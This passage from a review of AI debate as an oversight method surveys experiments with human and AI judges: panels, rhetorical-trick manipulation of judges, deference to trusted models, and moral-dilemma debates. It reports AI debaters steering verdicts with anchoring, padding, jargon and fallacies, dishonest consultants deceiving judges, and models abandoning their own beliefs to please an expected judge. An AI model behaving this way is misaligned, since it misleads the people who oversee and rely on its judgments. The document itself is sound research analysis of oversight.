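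However, 20 out of 45 is still less than half. In every human condition, the judges who began with the false belief ended with an accuracy of 48 per cent or less, which is below chance. A developer who trained on their verdicts would reward the wrong answer more often than the right one, even after a debate that had considerably improved their judgment.

These judges held their opinions weakly. Their average confidence before the debate was 58 on a scale from 0 to 100. Carro and colleagues chose unfamiliar subjects partly because familiarity affects how strongly people favour information that confirms their beliefs. Few people's sense of identity depends on a subject such as how much energy a European fusion reactor produced. The COVID-19 experiment is more informative about stubborn opinions, although its comparison of the two protocols is less clean.

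### Testing a related claim

Learning from a debate that supersonic passenger aircraft existed should help someone answer other questions about them. She should be more likely to accept, for example, that an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight rather than a test flight that showed the technology could not work. Carro and colleagues had 89 people read a debate on one claim and then asked them about a different claim on the same subject. Participants were right about the second claim 58.4 per cent of the time, compared with 50.6 per cent for the original claim before the debate.

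The researchers take this score of 58.4 per cent as a sign that the benefit carries over, since it is almost identical to the 57.6 per cent for judges asked about the claim they had seen debated. However, the comparison is weak evidence because its 95 per cent confidence interval is wide. Judges asked about a related claim may have done anywhere from 13 points worse to 15 points better than judges asked about the debated one, so the benefit may not carry over at all. The 58.4 per cent score is also not reliably above chance. The before and after questions were different, so one may have been easier than the other.

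The idea behind the test suits ethics, where it might distinguish a person who has accepted a reason from one who has only changed her verdict. Suppose the woman decides that creating the barely good life is wrong because a creator who could do better owes more to what it creates. One would expect her to have similar doubts about a farmer who could breed contented animals but instead breeds animals whose lives are just worth living. If she has none, either she sees a difference between the cases or the argument changed little beyond her verdict on the first one.

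### Three judges instead of one

A developer does not have to rely on one person's verdict. The simplest remedy for individual mistakes is to show the same debate to several people and take a vote. If each of three judges is right with probability p, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right with probability

3p² − 2p³.

Majority voting improves accuracy when judges are right more often than wrong, and otherwise reduces it. If each judge is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right 65 per cent of the time, a modest gain. If each is right 44 per cent of the time, roughly the accuracy of the false-belief judges after debate, the majority is right only 41 per cent of the time.

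After the experiment, Carro and colleagues grouped people who had read the same debate into 72 panels of three, whose members never met. By simple majority, the panels were right in 43.1 per cent of cases before the debate and 62.5 per cent after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised these figures to 45.8 and 65.3 per cent, the best result of any human protocol they tried. The improvement from before to after the debate was significant under both voting methods, but in this sample weighting by confidence produced only two more correct panels after the debate, 47 instead of 45.

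After a debate, confident judges may deserve a little more trust than others. Of the judges who had read a debate, 61.3 per cent were right overall, compared with 75 per cent of the roughly one quarter who rated their confidence at 85 or higher. Weighting judges' answers by confidence would be much less useful after a consultancy, where average confidence rose from 57 to 73 while accuracy fell slightly.

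The figure of 65.3 per cent also averages two groups of panels with very different results. Final accuracy was 86.1 per cent in the 36 panels where most members began with the true general belief, and 44.4 per cent in the 36 where most began with the false one. The overall figure therefore depends on the even split. If nine panels in ten had leaned towards the false belief, the same rates would have produced an overall accuracy of about 49 per cent.

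When most potential judges share a mistake, a larger panel is more likely to choose the wrong answer by majority vote. On scientific questions, a developer could in principle find out which way a panel leans and correct for it. On the question about the barely good life, the developer could find out which side most of the panel started on, but not whether that side needed correcting.

### Talking it over

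A developer might let the judges talk to each other as well as vote. A judge who noticed a false step in the debate could point it out to the others, as a second debater would. Carro and colleagues put the group of 127 into chat rooms of two to four judges for three to ten minutes, with a coordinator who encouraged everyone to speak but took no side.

The discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0 per cent before it and 62.2 per cent after. Six people switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and seven switched from right to wrong. Average confidence still rose from 66 to 71. In the group of 105, each participant talked with two AI models, one arguing for each statement, without being told what they were. Accuracy rose from 54.3 to 57.1 per cent, a net gain of three people, and confidence rose from 71 to 76.

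The most likely reason is that none of the judges had anything to add. They had all read the same debate, none was an expert, and the instructions forbade them to look anything up. Unlike the second debater in the spy story, they could not produce a missing passage.

Discussion might help more on a moral question, where people can contribute considerations without looking anything up. A judge who has cared for a severely ill child may think of something about barely good lives that neither debater mentioned. The experiment gives no evidence about this. It does suggest that a panel's growing confidence during a discussion is weak evidence that the discussion is helping, and a developer without an answer key would have little other evidence to use.

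### Panels of AI judges

The results for AI judges differed enough from those for human judges that the two should not be mixed. Most of the models already knew a good deal about the subjects, so Carro and colleagues usually had to give them a prior belief. They instructed a model to answer as someone who accepted the true or the false general statement, and to revise that view if the debate offered strong enough reasons.

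A single consultant moved Claude Sonnet 4 away from the belief it had been given, while debate moved it further towards that belief. After consultancy, its accuracy fell from 92 to 75 per cent when it had been given the true belief and rose from 11 to 21 per cent when it had been given the false one. After debate, its accuracy rose from 91.4 to 93.4 per cent with the true belief and fell from 13.1 to 8.1 per cent with the false one, although neither change is significant by itself. Results for other models varied. With the false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5 to 20.2 per cent after debate, whereas GPT-5.2's fell from 16.7 to 5.6 per cent.

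A judge that behaved like Claude Sonnet 4 would be hard to steer in a debate because it would become more confident in its initial belief, whichever side argued better. By contrast, the human judges who began with the false belief moved towards the truth after a debate, and those who began with the true belief mostly kept it.

The AI panels also responded differently to discussion. In panels made up entirely of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority tended to give in, and they gave in more often when they were right:

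| Panel of AI judges | Correct minority gave way | Incorrect minority gave way |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges, mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges, mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

The pattern reversed in the mixed panels. This was clear for panels of seven (p < .001) but could be chance for panels of three (p = .21). Discussion also raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent, but it did not make uniform panels more accurate. Requiring three copies of one model to reach a consensus reduced their accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent.

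Carro and colleagues suggest that the results from the uniform panels could challenge the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They also suggest that a model told to believe something false may stick to its instructions more firmly than a model told to believe something true, which seems at least as likely an explanation. The judges were also talking among themselves rather than debating, and none of them stood to gain by exposing another's mistake. The reason for the reversal is unclear too, because the mixed panels used models from several companies and gave them invented demographic backgrounds, and either could have made the difference.

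If AI judges could stand in for people, researchers could run thousands of debates cheaply. The COVID-19 researchers tried to imitate their human judges by describing each one's background and beliefs to a model. After debate, these imitations were right 78.5 per cent of the time and the people 70.1 per cent, according to *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. But a more accurate judge can still be a poor guide to what would persuade a person. Without the descriptions, GPT-4o judged the same claims under the same protocol and agreed with the human judges only 68 per cent of the time in debate, where chance would give 50. With the descriptions, agreement was 66 per cent.

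### Strong opinions, with and without sources

Prior beliefs are awkward to study because, as Carro and colleagues point out, the subjects on which people hold the strongest opinions, such as divisive political questions, often have no agreed answer to score them against. COVID-19 is a partial exception, because people took sides over it but many of the disputed claims can be checked. This makes it the closest of the checkable subjects to a moral dispute. It is somewhat reassuring that sceptical judges did no worse than mainstream ones when they heard both sides, though those judges had been selected for their thoughtfulness.

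The COVID-19 debaters, though, had sources that favoured the truth. Accurate pages were plentiful, while the researchers often had to search unreliable sites to find support for the false verdict. Two AI models classified the debaters' tactics. The most common by far was bringing up conflicting evidence, which both models detected for 67 per cent of the claims, while appeals to empathy and attempts to build rapport were rare. In such a debate, the debater on the correct side starts with more and better material, and a judge can do fairly well just by noticing who has it.

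Able philosophers have argued on both sides of the question about the barely good life. If one answer is wrong, we have no reason to expect respectable support for it to be harder to find. The question also has no equivalent of Concorde, a single fact that a judge may half remember and that refutes the opposing case once a debater mentions it.

The lack of a known answer would also change what the experiment could show. Suppose 92 people read a debate about creating the being, and 19 of them move from thinking it wrong to thinking it permissible while 4 move the other way. In the supersonic debates and others like them, the same numbers were evidence that judges had learned something, because the 19 had moved towards the truth. Here they might mean either that one side had the better argument or that its conclusion was more comfortable to accept, and the count would not show which.

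## Detective-story debates in which one side uses rhetorical tricks

Liu and colleagues used detective stories to test whether presentation can decide a debate. They changed how one side argued but kept its evidence the same.

### Four mysteries with two suspects each

The researchers used four short mysteries with published solutions. In one, somebody steals a diamond necklace from a rich woman's bedroom during a party. One AI debater correctly accused Fiona, a guest whose pointed heels had left marks in the carpet. The other accused a colonel whose baggy suit had pockets large enough to hide the necklace. To make the wrong answer plausible in every story, the researchers chose the innocent character whom readers of a mystery website had suspected most often.

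Judges never saw the story itself. They read six speeches, in which each side set the scene, made its accusation and then rebutted the other. Both debaters could draw on the whole story, and their instructions forbade them to invent facts. Liu and colleagues first generated a plain debate for each story. They then had the model rewrite one side's accusation and rebuttal to exploit one of four weaknesses in judges:

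- anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever one hears first
- a preference for longer arguments
- trust in technical or legal-sounding language
- a failure to notice fallacies

The side accusing the culprit used each trick in some debates, and the side accusing the innocent suspect used it in others. The other side's speeches were left unchanged. This produced 64 manipulated debates in addition to the 4 without tricks. Each of the 369 people recruited online judged one debate.

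### Verdicts moved and accuracy did not

Side A is the side that spoke first, which accused the culprit in two stories and the innocent suspect in the other two.

| Debate | Judges | Chose side A |
|---|---|---|
| No trick | 72 | 70.8% |
| Trick in side A's speeches | 148 | 66.9% |
| Trick in side B's speeches | 149 | 49.7% |

Side A did 17 points better when it used the rhetorical trick than when its opponent did. S. Liu and colleagues report half of this difference as the steering effect, an average shift of 8.6 points towards the side using the trick (95 per cent interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = .002).

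From the published counts, judges were right in 51.4 per cent of the plain debates and 51.5 per cent of the manipulated ones. The totals imply that they were right about 60 per cent of the time when the true side had the trick and about 43 per cent when the false side had it. These differences cancelled out, so overall accuracy alone would make the tricks look harmless. Because Liu and colleagues gave the tricks to each side in turn, they could see that judges were following the trick in either case. If they had given the tricks only to the false side, they would have found that rhetoric makes judges less accurate, and if only to the true side, more accurate.

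Adding judges would make this problem worse. If every debate had the odds in the table, a majority vote among three independent judges would raise the steering effect from 17 points to about 25. Giving more weight to confident judges would not help either. Judges who rated their confidence 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time, and more confident judges were, if anything, slightly more likely to side with the debater who used the trick.

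The experiment can't show which tricks work best. The estimated shifts were 11.1 points for length, 9.2 for anchoring, 7.2 for jargon and 7.1 for fallacies, but each estimate is based on only about 75 judges, and none is statistically significant on its own. The estimate for length is also the hardest to interpret, because the longer speeches included an extra supporting reason, and judges who preferred them may have been responding to that.

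### How much weight the result can bear

Liu and colleagues screened the manipulated debates before using them. Six AI models judged each debate, and the researchers kept it only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. Otherwise they generated it again. In the debates they kept, side A won 65 per cent of the AI models' votes when it used the trick and 15 per cent when its opponent did, a steering effect of 50 points. Because the researchers selected debates that swayed these models, the result doesn't show how easily AI judges are swayed in general. The effect on people was a third as large, and it might have been even smaller without the screening.

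The 8.6-point figure is probably too high for a debater who happens to be long-winded. It may be too low for a debater trained on human verdicts, because training would in effect screen rhetorical tricks for much longer and test them on people.

The judges were crowd workers who earned $4.50 for a task meant to take fifteen minutes, plus 50 cents for a correct verdict. The software let them finish a debate in little more than a minute, and Liu and colleagues excluded 29 people for reading implausibly fast. The remaining judges could not question the debaters, and they were barely more accurate than chance. People who can't tell which side has the better evidence may well judge by style instead. More careful judges with better evidence, like those who checked quotations in the spy story, might be harder to sway. But someone judging a philosophical debate may also struggle to tell which side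 has the better case, so the judges' low accuracy isn't a good reason to dismiss the result here.

The debates also covered only four stories. The statistical model treats the 369 verdicts as independent and doesn't account for differences between stories, so the interval is a better guide to how other judges might decide these mysteries than to how judges might decide new ones.

Liu and colleagues also found that judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41 per cent when that debater spoke second. They attribute the difference to speaking order. However, each story had a fixed order, so they were comparing two stories with two others, and the second pair may have been harder. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to show judges the same debate in both orders, as psychologists do with moral cases. The main result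 doesn't have this problem, because the study tested the trick with each side in all four stories.

### Could an opponent cancel the trick?

When Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's speeches to add rhetorical tricks, they left the other side's rebuttal unchanged, so it still answered the plain version. A real opponent could have told the judge that a speech was padded or that its conclusion did not follow. The experiment therefore measures how much a trick changes verdicts when nobody points it out. It doesn't show how much of that effect would remain if the opponent could respond.

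Compared with the plain debates, side A did 21 points worse when side B, which spoke last, had the trick, but no better when side A had it. This may mean that tricks work best in a final speech, which even an opponent who is otherwise free to respond can't answer. The difference may also be due to chance, since only 72 people judged the plain debates, or side A may already have been doing about as well as it could.

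Some indirect evidence suggests that exposure would help. After the verdict, the researchers asked judges which side had seemed more biased. The 88 who correctly named the manipulated side had chosen it 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the others. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who recognise a trick may discount it. But judges are probably more likely to call a side biased after rejecting it, which would produce the same pattern even if none of them had noticed a trick.

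Most judges probably didn't notice the rhetorical tricks. In the manipulated debates, 55 per cent reported biased arguing, but so did 49 per cent in the plain debates, which contained none. Judges who said they were familiar with a type of trick sided with the debater using it just as often as those who were not. A general warning about rhetoric would therefore probably help little. An opponent would have to show the judge what was wrong with a particular passage.

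The judge must then recognise the honest debater's point, which doesn't always happen. Michael and colleagues found that the judge had missed a clear argument by the honest debater in 38 per cent of the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict. Khan and colleagues listed misreading or missed evidence among the causes of a quarter of the wrong verdicts in their debates. For some tricks, a rule may work better than an opponent. For example, a word limit stops padding even if no one objects to it, as Kenton, Janzer and colleagues found when their AI critics' replies grew too long.

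In a detective story, an opponent can also answer a trick by pointing to physical evidence. Of the judges who explained their verdict on the necklace, 29 of the 34 who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the other 16. An opponent could have pointed those 16 back to the marks in the carpet. In the debate about the barely good life, an opponent can still expose a fallacy, but it is harder to say what else counts as a trick. A debater who opens with billions of barely good lives may be anchoring the judge, or may be starting with that side's strongest consideration. The debaters would probably disagree about which, and the judge would have to decide that too.

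### An adviser who is usually right

Judges may also favour one side because of who they think is speaking. In the consultancies described so far, the experimenters assigned the consultant the wrong answer to defend half the time, but people who consult a capable AI system normally expect it to be right. Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes, may lead them to look for reasons to agree with it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied this tendency in people checking the answers of a model they knew to be usually but not always right.

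Recchia and colleagues first re-examined a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, which found that people talking to a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. Bowman's group suggested that cross-examining the model had helped. In the transcripts, Recchia and colleagues found that people who answered factual questions correctly had sent fewer messages on average (4.5) than people who answered incorrectly (5.6). Accuracy was highest when people had not consulted the model at all. A second dataset from the same group, with a stronger model, showed the same pattern.

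Recchia and colleagues infer that many participants answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. If so, part of the benefit came from participants having knowledge that the model lacked. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) argue in an extended version of *Confirmation Bias* that this advantage will shrink as models learn more. The transcripts fit that account but don't prove it, since harder questions would also lead to longer conversations and more mistakes. The pattern was also absent from the reading-comprehension questions, where participants had little relevant knowledge.

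Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, so that few participants would know the answers. In the first, 192 people each discussed four questions with a model whose initial answer was right on three of them. Before the conversation, half the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers, which amounts to a one-round debate.

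Reading both arguments made people defer less to the model. On average, the conversation multiplied the odds they gave to the model's answer by about 3 if they had read the arguments and by about 5 if they had not. Someone starting at 50 per cent would move to 74 per cent with the arguments and 83 per cent without them. In an unplanned analysis, people who had read both arguments were also more accurate on the questions the model got wrong. Overall, however, reading the arguments did not significantly improve accuracy. People who had read them were right 73 per cent of the time and those who had not were right 69 per cent of the time, while the model alone was right 75 per cent of the time.

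Of all this evidence, this comes closest to showing that a second argument reduces a trusted adviser's influence. It is weaker evidence that people can tell when to resist that influence. In 72 cases, someone chose the right answer although the model's initial answer was wrong, but in 20 of those the model changed its answer during the conversation. A correct verdict also doesn't show that the judge found the mistake. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) point out in *FindTheFlaws* that studies of AI oversight have mostly scored verdicts and focused far less on whether judges identify the actual flaw.

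The second experiment gave people much more time. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to check a model's answers to 48 questions, with about twenty minutes of online research for each. Half received a list of things to look up, which the same model had written. The lists did not help (73 per cent correct with them, 74 without), perhaps because many of the suggestions were poor. Experts thought only 39 per cent would lead a novice in a useful direction.

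When the model was wrong, people's confidence in its answer still rose, on average, after twenty minutes of research. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. Finding no contradiction is some evidence for an answer, so part of the increase may have been reasonable, and people moved further towards the model's answer when it was right. Ten other people researched the questions without seeing any AI answer and were right 73 per cent of the time, but that group was too small to show whether the model's answers helped.

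An opponent with the relevant knowledge could have pointed out the contradiction these people missed. Recchia and colleagues did not test a debate with several rounds, and they say their null results provide little evidence about stronger protocols. They also know of no published experiment in which any protocol helped human judges more than consulting a leading model that argues for its own answer. In the spy stories, debate did better than a consultant who was wrong half the time, but such a consultant is easier to beat.

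Judges who know or can guess which answer the system would give by default may also favour that answer before either debater has spoken, and a debate would not remove this problem. The woman might reason that a system so reliable on medicine and law is probably right about barely good lives too, although nobody has been able to check its record on such questions. A researcher could measure how much this matters by telling half the judges that the system favours one answer and half that it favours the other, then showing them all the same debate.

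## Moral dilemmas debated before an AI judge

The debates described so far were about questions with published answers. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* studied moral questions that have none, such as whether a teacher should overlook a student's cheating. The judge was also an AI system, so the results apply to people only indirectly. But the study tested both debate and consultancy, and the researchers recorded the debaters' own opinions beforehand.

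### What counts as a model's belief

The researchers collected 300 questions. They took 200 from a set of scenarios that each offer two possible actions, 50 from moral and causal puzzles in cognitive science papers, and 50 from a list of contentious opinion questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They put each question five times to four models: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. They instructed each model to take a clear stance in no more than 50 words, and counted its most frequent answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and discarded any that at least one model answered inconsistently, which left 145.

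A belief here means an answer that a model gives reliably, which the researchers admit is a fairly weak test. Removing the questions that models answered inconsistently probably also removed many of the hardest dilemmas. Those that remain include some that few people would need a debate to answer, such as whether a judge should take a bribe to free a guilty defendant and whether a personal trainer should invent qualifications.

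The researchers wanted to test lying in the ordinary sense of saying what one believes to be false. Earlier experiments had treated the debater with the wrong answer as the liar, but a debater who sincerely believed a wrong answer might defend it as well as its opponent defended the right one. Even without an answer key, the researchers could compare how well a model did when it argued for its own belief and when it argued against it.

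In the simultaneous debates, both sides wrote their speeches at the same time, with three turns of about 200 words each. Every pair of models debated every question twice, once on each side. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model, judged each debate in both orders of presentation, so each question received 24 verdicts. In consultancy, the consultants argued for each answer in turn, which produced eight verdicts per question.

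### The teacher and the cheating student

In one of the 145 questions, a high-school teacher catches a student cheating in an exam. The student has been through a hard time and must pass to move up a class. The question is whether the teacher should ignore the cheating. The researchers published their instructions to the models, so readers can work out how each protocol would handle it.

Suppose a consultant must argue that the teacher should ignore the cheating. The consultant might say that failing would set the student back a year, and that a private word would do more good than a punishment. The judge is instructed to probe for weaknesses, so it might ask what the teacher owes to the students who did not cheat. The consultant could reply that letting one student pass takes nothing away from the others. The judge asks one more question, hears the answer and gives its verdict.

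In a debate, the opponent could point out that the teacher can report the cheating and also ask the school to let the student retake the exam, so kindness doesn't require silence. A consultant arguing for silence would have no reason to mention this. The judge can see for itself that the teacher can both report the student and help them, much as the woman could see that creating one extra being replaces nobody.

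But the first debater might answer that this school never allows a second attempt, and the judge cannot check that, because the scenario is only a few sentences long and neither debater has read anything more. In the spy story, a debater who made something up risked contradicting a text that the opponent could quote. Here the judge can only notice that the scenario doesn't mention the school's policy, and give the claim little weight. Even if the debaters agreed on the facts, they would still disagree about whether fairness to the class matters more than kindness to one student. The judge can check whether a debater has contradicted itself or dodged an objection, but neither check settles which matters more.

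The judge's instructions also combined two tasks, deciding which debater had made the more convincing case and deciding which stance was right. The answers can differ, since someone could easily think that the teacher should report the cheating but that the debater who said so argued badly.

### The stronger debater usually won

Because each pair of models argued both sides of every question, a model's win rate doesn't depend on having the easier side. It can also be converted into the steering effect S. Call the two answers A and B. Let p be the probability that the judge picks A when the stronger debater defends it, and q the probability when the weaker one does. The stronger debater wins with probability p when it has A and 1 − q when it has B, so its average win rate is

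w = (p + 1 − q)/2, and therefore S = p − q = 2w − 1.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* reports the win rates but not S. The last column below assumes that the win rates count every verdict, as the study's definition implies.

| More successful debater | Opponent | Win rate | Steering effect S |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 80% | 0.60 |
| o3 | GPT-4o | 69% | 0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63% | 0.26 |
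| o3 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 61% | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | 56% | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 56% | 0.12 |

When o3 debated Gemini 2.0 Flash, switching the side o3 argued changed the probability of a given verdict by 60 percentage points on average. So having an opponent does not by itself prevent a debater from steering the verdict, and a weak opponent may do very little to prevent it. A developer can avoid much of this problem by having two copies of the same model debate, though the model may still argue one side better than the other.

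### Sincere debaters and a judge with opinions

All four models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. The researchers take this as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. It is at least as likely that the models did better because the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared their opinions. For example, a model that thinks the teacher should report the cheating would do better on that side if the judge thought so too. The study never recorded the judge's own opinions, so it can't rule this out.

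In simultaneous debates, the judge gave its most common answer to a question 84.5 per cent of the time, and the researchers suggest that its prior beliefs substantially influenced its verdicts. Yet no question received the same verdict all 24 times. A judge that favoured one answer to each question, but could sometimes be persuaded otherwise by a much better debater, would produce both this consistency and the win rates in the table.

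Ratings of the arguments also suggest that something other than their quality decided the verdicts. The researchers had another model, GPT-5-chat, compare pairs of arguments by the same debater on the same question, one for the debater's belief and one against it. GPT-5-chat more often preferred the argument against the belief for relevance, clarity and use of evidence (p < .0001 for each), yet debaters were less persuasive when arguing that side. The researchers speculate that lying takes more effort and produces more elaborate arguments. A model may also have to work harder for a side that is difficult to defend. However, GPT-5-chat's ratings may be no more reliable than the judge's verdicts.

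In consultancy, the judge gave its usual answer only 77.7 per cent of the time. The true gap between the protocols is probably a little wider than it looks, because a judge appears more consistent when it gives fewer verdicts. One deciding by coin toss would appear 64 per cent consistent over eight verdicts but only 58 per cent over 24. A lone advocate seems to have moved this judge more than two opposing ones did. This is consistent with debate protecting judges from steering, but debate may have done so by leaving the judge with the opinion it already had.

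### Choosing a side and speaking second

The researchers also ran sequential debates, in which the second debater reads the first one's speech before replying. The first debater chose its side after reading a description of the judge's character, which the researchers had written to conflict with the debater's belief. One description portrayed a vindictive person inclined towards vigilante justice. In both debate and consultancy, the models often abandoned their own belief for the side they expected the judge to like. They rarely did so without a description.

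If debaters can choose their answers, as Irving and colleagues allowed in the original game, both may argue that creating the barely good life is permissible because they expect the woman to think so. She will then hear no opposing argument. Assigning each debater a side avoids this.

In five of the six pairings, the second speaker won far more often than chance would explain. The researchers attribute this to the judge's bias towards whoever speaks second. That speaker has an extra chance to attack and always gets the last word. But the first speaker had often picked a side it did not believe in to please an imaginary judge. The actual judge never saw that judge's character description and was told to be objective, so it may well have preferred the side left to the second speaker. Reversing the order of the two models doesn't fully rule out this explanation, because the new first speaker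 chose its side in the same way. Because of the finding, Carro and colleagues used only simultaneous debates in their later experiment on scientific claims, an easy precaution that makes sense under either explanation.

### Why the study cannot report accuracy

The dilemmas have no correct answers to score against, so the results show which debaters persuaded Claude 3.5 Haiku, but not whether it was right to be persuaded. If o3 convinces the judge that the teacher should ignore the cheating, the win rate doesn't show whether o3 found a consideration that Gemini 2.0 Flash missed or whether it made a poor position sound good.

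The success of sincere debaters is ambiguous for the same reason. If all four models have the same mistaken belief about cheating, a protocol that favours sincere debaters will favour the mistake. Philosophers who disagree about barely good lives mostly mean what they say, so detecting insincerity would not help the woman much in choosing between them. This study didn't attempt the separate problem of finding a substitute for accuracy.

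### Which model answers first

A larger study of moral disputes suggests that the second-speaker advantage is not a stable feature of AI judges, which would make it harder for a developer to correct. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, took 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were at fault, choosing those on which commenters disagreed most. Two or three models then judged who was to blame and explained why, read each other's answers and could revise their own, for up to four rounds. No model had a side to defend and there was no separate judge, so this was a discussion more than a debate.

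When GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave their first answers at the same time, they agreed on 66 per cent of the posts. When GPT-4.1 could read Claude's answer first, they agreed immediately on nearly 90 per cent. When Claude could read GPT-4.1's answer first, they agreed immediately on about 40 per cent. This is an order effect, a change of verdict caused only by the order in which arguments appear, and its size depended heavily on the model. Each verdict already given in a round made the odds that GPT-4.1 would choose the same one about 9 times higher. The odds were about 5 times higher for Gemini 2.0 Flash and almost unchanged for Claude.

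GPT-4.1 was also the least likely of the three to change its verdict once it had answered. In the simultaneous format, it changed its first verdict in 3 per cent of its discussions with Claude and in fewer than 1 per cent of those with Gemini, while the other two changed theirs in between 28 and 41 per cent. So it followed others readily before it had given its own verdict, but hardly at all afterwards. If people are similar, asking judges for an opinion before a debate, as most of the experiments with human judges did, may make them less likely to change their minds.

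The study can't show whether GPT-4.1 responded to Claude's reasoning or merely copied its verdict, because GPT-4.1 received both together. Sachdeva and van Nuenen also ran each discussion only once, so the verdict on a single post might differ on another run.

### Neutral until asked to judge

An AI judge could also rule that a question is open. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on about 900 questions that tend to divide people, including moral dilemmas, matters of taste and unsolved scientific problems. Each model answered the questions directly, judged pairs of opposing answers, and judged three-round debates between two copies of a model. It could declare itself neutral or call a tie in every role.

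The models were generally most neutral when they answered directly and least neutral when they compared two answers. After a debate, nearly all of them took sides on moral dilemmas and controversial questions more often than when they answered directly. Radharapu and colleagues regard this as a failure to preserve neutrality, but it isn't necessarily one, because people may disagree about a question that has a right answer, and a judge who hears a decisive argument should stop being neutral. The researchers accept that some disputed questions call for a definite stance, and their question set includes whether Adam and Eve were real historical figures.

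The verdicts are suspicious because the arguments were so evenly matched. When judges scored each answer separately out of ten, the two sides differed by only 1.13 points on average. A judge that then picks a winner is probably relying on a small difference in presentation or on its own leaning. Radharapu and colleagues favour the second explanation because changing the debaters made little difference to the results. But the figure that stayed stable was how often the judge called a tie, which could stay the same even if the judge chose different winners with different debaters.

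Neutrality also depended on how the prompt was worded. On 43 moral dilemmas that had split human respondents, GPT-4o gave a neutral answer 84 per cent of the time when the prompt offered one, and 30 per cent of the time when it didn't. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* drew some of its dilemmas from the same collection, and its prompt forbade neutral answers. Some of the "beliefs" it recorded may therefore be little more than a model's leaning when forced to choose.

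### Experiments with people

These findings about AI judges may not carry over to human ones. Even AI judges differ from one another in how they respond to debate. Carro and colleagues showed models debates on scientific claims without giving them a prior belief. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though that fall could be due to chance (p = .068).

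A search of the preprint server arXiv on 4 December 2026 found no experiment comparing people who heard two AI systems debate a moral or philosophical question with people who heard only one side. The search covered no other database, so such an experiment may exist elsewhere. Some studies come close. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Experience*, explored using debates among several AI personas to reduce confirmation bias on controversial issues. *DeliberationBench* (2026) analysed 4,088 conversations in which people discussed policy questions with a single model and heard no opposing advocate. About 44 per cent of participants said the conversation had changed their views.

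The closest match is a small experiment in *Bias in the Mirror* (Rennard, Xypolopoulos and Vazirgiannis, 2024). Twenty people rated their agreement with 16 statements on a scale from −10 to 10, read debates written by GPT-4, and rated the statements again. The topics included religion, race and sexuality, as well as misinformation and deliberate nonsense, such as the claim that drawing circles is healthier than drawing triangles. Ratings changed noticeably on the misinformation and the nonsense, but none of the 20 people changed their rating on abortion rights.

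That could mean that the two sides' arguments cancelled each other out, or that these 20 people would not have changed their views whatever they read. Rennard and colleagues had no group that read only one side, so their results cannot show which explanation is right.

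## Competing human advocates in legal and political experiments

Long before AI debaters existed, psychologists studied competing human advocates in mock trials, and political scientists studied them in opinion surveys. Many of the questions were about values, such as how much force a person may use in self-defence, so the researchers could count how many verdicts changed but not how many were right.

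### A tavern brawl

In *Adversary Presentation and Bias in Legal Decisionmaking* (1972), John Thibaut, Laurens Walker and Allan Lind asked whether two opposing advocates help a judge who already expects the defendant to be guilty. College students acted as judges and had to decide whether a man who was assaulted in a tavern fight had used more force against his attacker than the law allows.

*Procedural Justice* (Diamond and Zeisel, 1977) describes an experiment in which researchers first biased half the judges against a man by reading them a series of cases in which conduct like his had mostly been unlawful. Every judge then heard the same fifty short statements of fact, half suggesting that the man had acted lawfully and half that he had not. For some judges, two students read out the statements, one sitting at a table marked "prosecution" and reading the damaging facts, the other at a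 table marked "defense" and reading the favourable ones. For the other judges, one person read out all fifty, still in two blocks. The researchers varied which block came first.

The number of presenters made no significant difference to the unbiased judges. Damaska reports in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision* (1975) that biased judges found the man guilty significantly less often when they heard two opposing presenters, but he doesn't give the size of the difference.

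By the end, both groups had heard all the facts, so this wasn't a comparison of debate with consultancy. The second presenter can't have helped by supplying missing information, as the opponent did in the spy story. A better clue comes from a measurement taken halfway through, when the biased judges had heard only the facts that pointed to guilt and the gap between the groups was widest. The defence had not yet spoken, so the judges who had heard the prosecutor knew exactly the same facts as those who had heard the neutral presenter, yet they resisted their bias better.

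Diamond and Zeisel suggest that judges expect an advocate to be partial and discount what she tells them, but are less critical of a neutral presenter. If so, much of the protection came from the sign on the table. A developer could provide that protection without a second debater by telling the woman in the opening example that the AI system had been assigned its side. But in the study by Michael and colleagues, dishonest consultants deceived many judges despite a similar warning. The judges in the tavern case also knew that a defence was coming, which may have helped them keep an open mind.

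### Whether the bias was a mistake

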